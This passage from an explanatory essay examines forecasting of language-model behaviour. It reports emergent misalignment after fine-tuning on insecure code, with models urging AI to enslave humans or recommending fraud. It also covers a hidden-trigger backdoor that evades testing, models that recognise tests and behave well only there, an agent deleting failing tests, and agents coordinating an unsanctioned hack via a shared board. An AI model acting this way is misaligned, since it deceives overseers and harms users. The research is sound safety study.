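Comparing abilities with demands can also explain a failure. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, it should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is lower than the second demand. Reducing that demand should help, but reducing the third should not.

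The best forecasts came from separate statistical models rather than from this comparison. The researchers trained one for each of 15 language models to predict success directly from a question's demand levels and how easy its answer was to guess. They compared this method with two that used the question's text instead. The table gives each method's ranking score for telling questions that the language model got right from those it got wrong. As with the bracket networks, guessing would score 0.5.

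| Questions to forecast | Demand ratings | Summary of the question's words | Language model trained to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | Much lower | Much lower |

The demand ratings predicted performance no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but better on new ones. The forecast probabilities were also accurate on average, with a typical error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

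The ranking score fell most on new benchmarks for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks contained too few questions hard enough for such models. If so, forecasting the success of today's stronger models will require harder questions. Two of the 18 scales measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes to answer. These aren't abilities in the ordinary sense, though they may contribute a good deal to the forecasts.

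All this concerns questions with a known right answer. A model that can write a secure program may not do so, and whether it does depends on its traits.

### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and others unintentionally gave GPT-4o a trait by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes the 6,000 examples as answers to programming requests, each with a security flaw that the answer did not mention. After this training, the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of cases, according to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*. But it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and recommended fraud or violence to a user who wanted to make money quickly.

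Betley and others called this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned model gave such answers to a set of neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*, which covers the version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

The effect did not appear when the team trained models on secure code. It also did not appear with insecure code that users had explicitly requested, for instance for teaching, even though the answers were identical to the original insecure ones. When the team trained a model to write insecure code only if the request contained a certain trigger, the model became malicious only when the trigger was present, so someone who tested it without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

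Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and The Decoder reports that they rated the actual results as highly surprising. This suggests that people who knew a lot about language models did not expect these results, although ratings of surprise are not probability forecasts.

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* reports a replication of the experiment and offers a milder reading. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the replicated model answered that it would make kindness mandatory, which is odd but hardly evil. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a stricter standard that counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers, and still found the effect. They also produced it with bad advice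 about health, law and car maintenance, so the effect is not specific to code.

Emergent misalignment is less universal than the early reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and the effect was concentrated in families of very large models. The models usually mastered the narrow task before becoming misaligned, so stopping the training early avoided the problem in most cases. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned and realign them repeatedly.

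The label "misaligned" may be too coarse to predict what a model will do. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. The overall rate is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will deceive its users.

### Forecasting a trait before training

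Runjin Chen and others proposed a way to forecast such changes in 2025, using what they called persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to find one from nothing more than a description of a trait. Researchers have the model answer questions under instructions to show the trait, then under instructions to show its opposite. The vector is the difference between the averages of its internal activity:

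v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activity while it runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it.

Chen and others reported that they could predict how fine-tuning would change a model's traits by comparing the answers in the training examples with those the model would have given to the same requests. They measured how far the difference in the model's activity between the two sets of answers pointed along the trait's vector. For example, suppose that two numbers describe the activity and that the vector for "evil", scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8). If the activity for the training answers differs from that for the model's own by (2, 1), the projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which predicts a shift towards evil. If it differs by (0.5, −1), the projection is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, which predicts a small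 shift the other way.

These forecasts are possible partly because the directions exist before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the directions form early in a model's original training, and that a vector taken from that stage can still steer the finished model. Fine-tuning may therefore strengthen a trait the model could already imitate rather than create a new one.

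Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion by using sparse autoencoders to describe a model's activity as features. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it to give bad advice. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment. In some cases, the feature's activity indicated misalignment before any appeared in a sample of the model's answers.

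By Woodward's standard, such a direction or feature helps explain the trait, because changing it changes the behaviour. But the explanation is limited. It doesn't show how the network computes a malicious answer, the way Nanda and colleagues showed how a network adds. It also doesn't explain why insecure code activates a toxic persona when the same code written for a class does not.

The names of the directions can also mislead. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) found that a direction called "impolite" distinguished contemptuous answers from others almost perfectly, with a ranking score of 0.98. The direction called "sycophantic" was hardly better than chance (0.57) at detecting whether an answer pushed back against the user, though one would expect a measure of flattery to detect this.

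Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that misalignment has a general direction. They compared directions from models trained on different data, using a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

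For their own forecast, they recorded the model's internal activity on each of 822 prompts before fine-tuning and measured its distance from the average for the training data. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data drew the most evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, compared with only −0.07 in the original models.

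This is a real forecast about new questions, but the correlation of −0.73 overstates its precision. The researchers averaged results over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer with the best correlation, so forecasts for single prompts would be less accurate. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activity before fine-tuning could predict which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards.

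Li, Dai and colleagues think their results refute the persona explanation, partly because a model told to act evil shows no link between how evil its answers are and how similar the prompt is to the training data. The results count against the idea that the whole model turns evil at once, but they are consistent with a persona that is stronger on prompts more similar to the training data.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Alignment Forecasting*. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on given data would noticeably increase a given fault, such as deception. For the final test they held back the five strongest models and some of the data, so that forecasters had to predict the behaviour of stronger models from that of weaker ones.

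| Forecaster | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| The model itself, asked about its own future behaviour | Below 0.5 |
| Leading language models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model trained to make these forecasts | 0.68 |
| A simple formula with four inputs | 0.80 |

A language model read the data and provided two of the formula's four inputs by rating how coherently the data encouraged the fault in question and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour of any kind. The other two inputs were how often the fault had appeared in earlier experiments and how often the model being trained already showed it. The formula depended mostly on the breadth rating. This fits the finding that narrow training can have broad effects, and may explain why forecasters do badly when they consider only whether the data matches the fault.

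The formula's Brier score, here the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.134. The fault increased in about 22% of the test cases, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17. The formula's error was therefore about a fifth lower. That is a clear improvement on the surprise of 2025, but far from enough to declare a set of training data safe.

Chen, Lee and colleagues also measured the faults with multiple-choice questions. When they removed the examples their method had flagged in a real training dataset, the models usually did better on those questions, but there was little sign of a benefit in open-ended conversations. Forecasting how a model will answer multiple-choice questions may therefore be little help in predicting what it will do.

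### Consistent and erratic errors

The intentional stance works best on a system that fails in the same direction every time. If an AI agent repeatedly deletes tests it can't pass, we can ascribe to it the goal of a clean report and predict that it will delete such tests again. If it fails differently on each attempt, we can't predict the next failure by ascribing a goal to it.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of each kind. They split the error into squared bias and variance, as Shmueli did, but they repeated the same task with one fixed model instead of refitting the model to new data. Bias then measures consistent error, and variance measures how much the results differ between attempts. What they call error-incoherence is the share due to variance:

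incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose an agent writes a program and automatic tests check it. If the program passes a given test with probability q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q). Two agents that each pass five of ten tests on average can still differ greatly in how predictable they are.

| | Average squared bias | Average variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
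| Agent A always passes the same five tests and fails the other five | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B passes each test half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After a few attempts, anyone can predict which tests agent A will fail. For agent B, a forecaster can give only the failure rate.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. Task difficulty did not fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

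Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistently on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Combining several attempts reduced incoherence.

The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this for tasks like the ones they tested, which mostly had a right answer that the model was trying to reach. It is weaker evidence about a system with an unwanted goal of its own. A burglar who tries a different window each night is still trying to get in, but he would seem incoherent if we measured only his choice of window. To rule out such a goal, researchers would have to check whether the system's varied actions tend towards the same result.

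### Groups of models

Tests usually examine one model at a time, but developers increasingly let many copies work together. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), by Ariel Flint Ashery and others, shows why test results may not carry over to groups. In its experiments, language models met repeatedly in pairs and tried to pick the same name from a list, using a memory of their earlier meetings. Groups settled on a shared name without central direction. Some groups tended to settle on particular names even when single models showed no preference in their first choice. This bias appeared only after the models had built up different memories by interacting.

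A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose that 12 of 24 agents use name A and 12 use name B. When two agents with different names meet, both adopt A with probability p and B otherwise. The probability that the whole group ends up with A is

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)¹²)

If p is 0.5, each name wins half the time, so the group settles on a convention but has no bias. If p is 0.55, A wins 92% of the time, and if p is 0.6, 99%. A tester who asked each agent for its first choice would find an even split and miss the bias, because the bias comes from how agents respond to a mismatch. A forecaster can still predict the group, but has to test agents with a history or test whole groups.

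Agents can also coordinate on more serious things than names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by outside evaluators, describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned shared message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Models that recognise a test

Forecasts from tests assume that a model behaves the same way in ordinary use as it does in tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading language models can often distinguish the two. The benchmark mixes transcripts of ordinary use with transcripts of tests that developers currently use. It measures how reliably each model recognises tests and how easily models recognise each test, so developers can also use it to find tests that are harder to spot.

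A model that recognises a test may or may not behave differently in it. If it does, even a large number of tests can give a badly wrong forecast. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of tests, or two cases in 1,000 instead of 20.

Testers who knew the recognition rate could divide the measured rate by the share of tests that the model did not recognise, and 0.2%/0.1 gives the correct 2%. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the recognition rate. If they believed that the model recognised 95% of tests, their estimate would double to 4%. The correction also assumes that the model behaves the same in unrecognised tests as in real use, which is hard to check without observing real use.

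This resembles reflexivity in human societies, except that the model responds to the measurement and not to a published forecast. Betley and others' model misbehaved only when a hidden trigger was present, whereas a model that recognises tests may misbehave only when the signs of a test are absent. In both cases, more tests of the same kind would increase the forecaster's confidence but not the forecast's accuracy.
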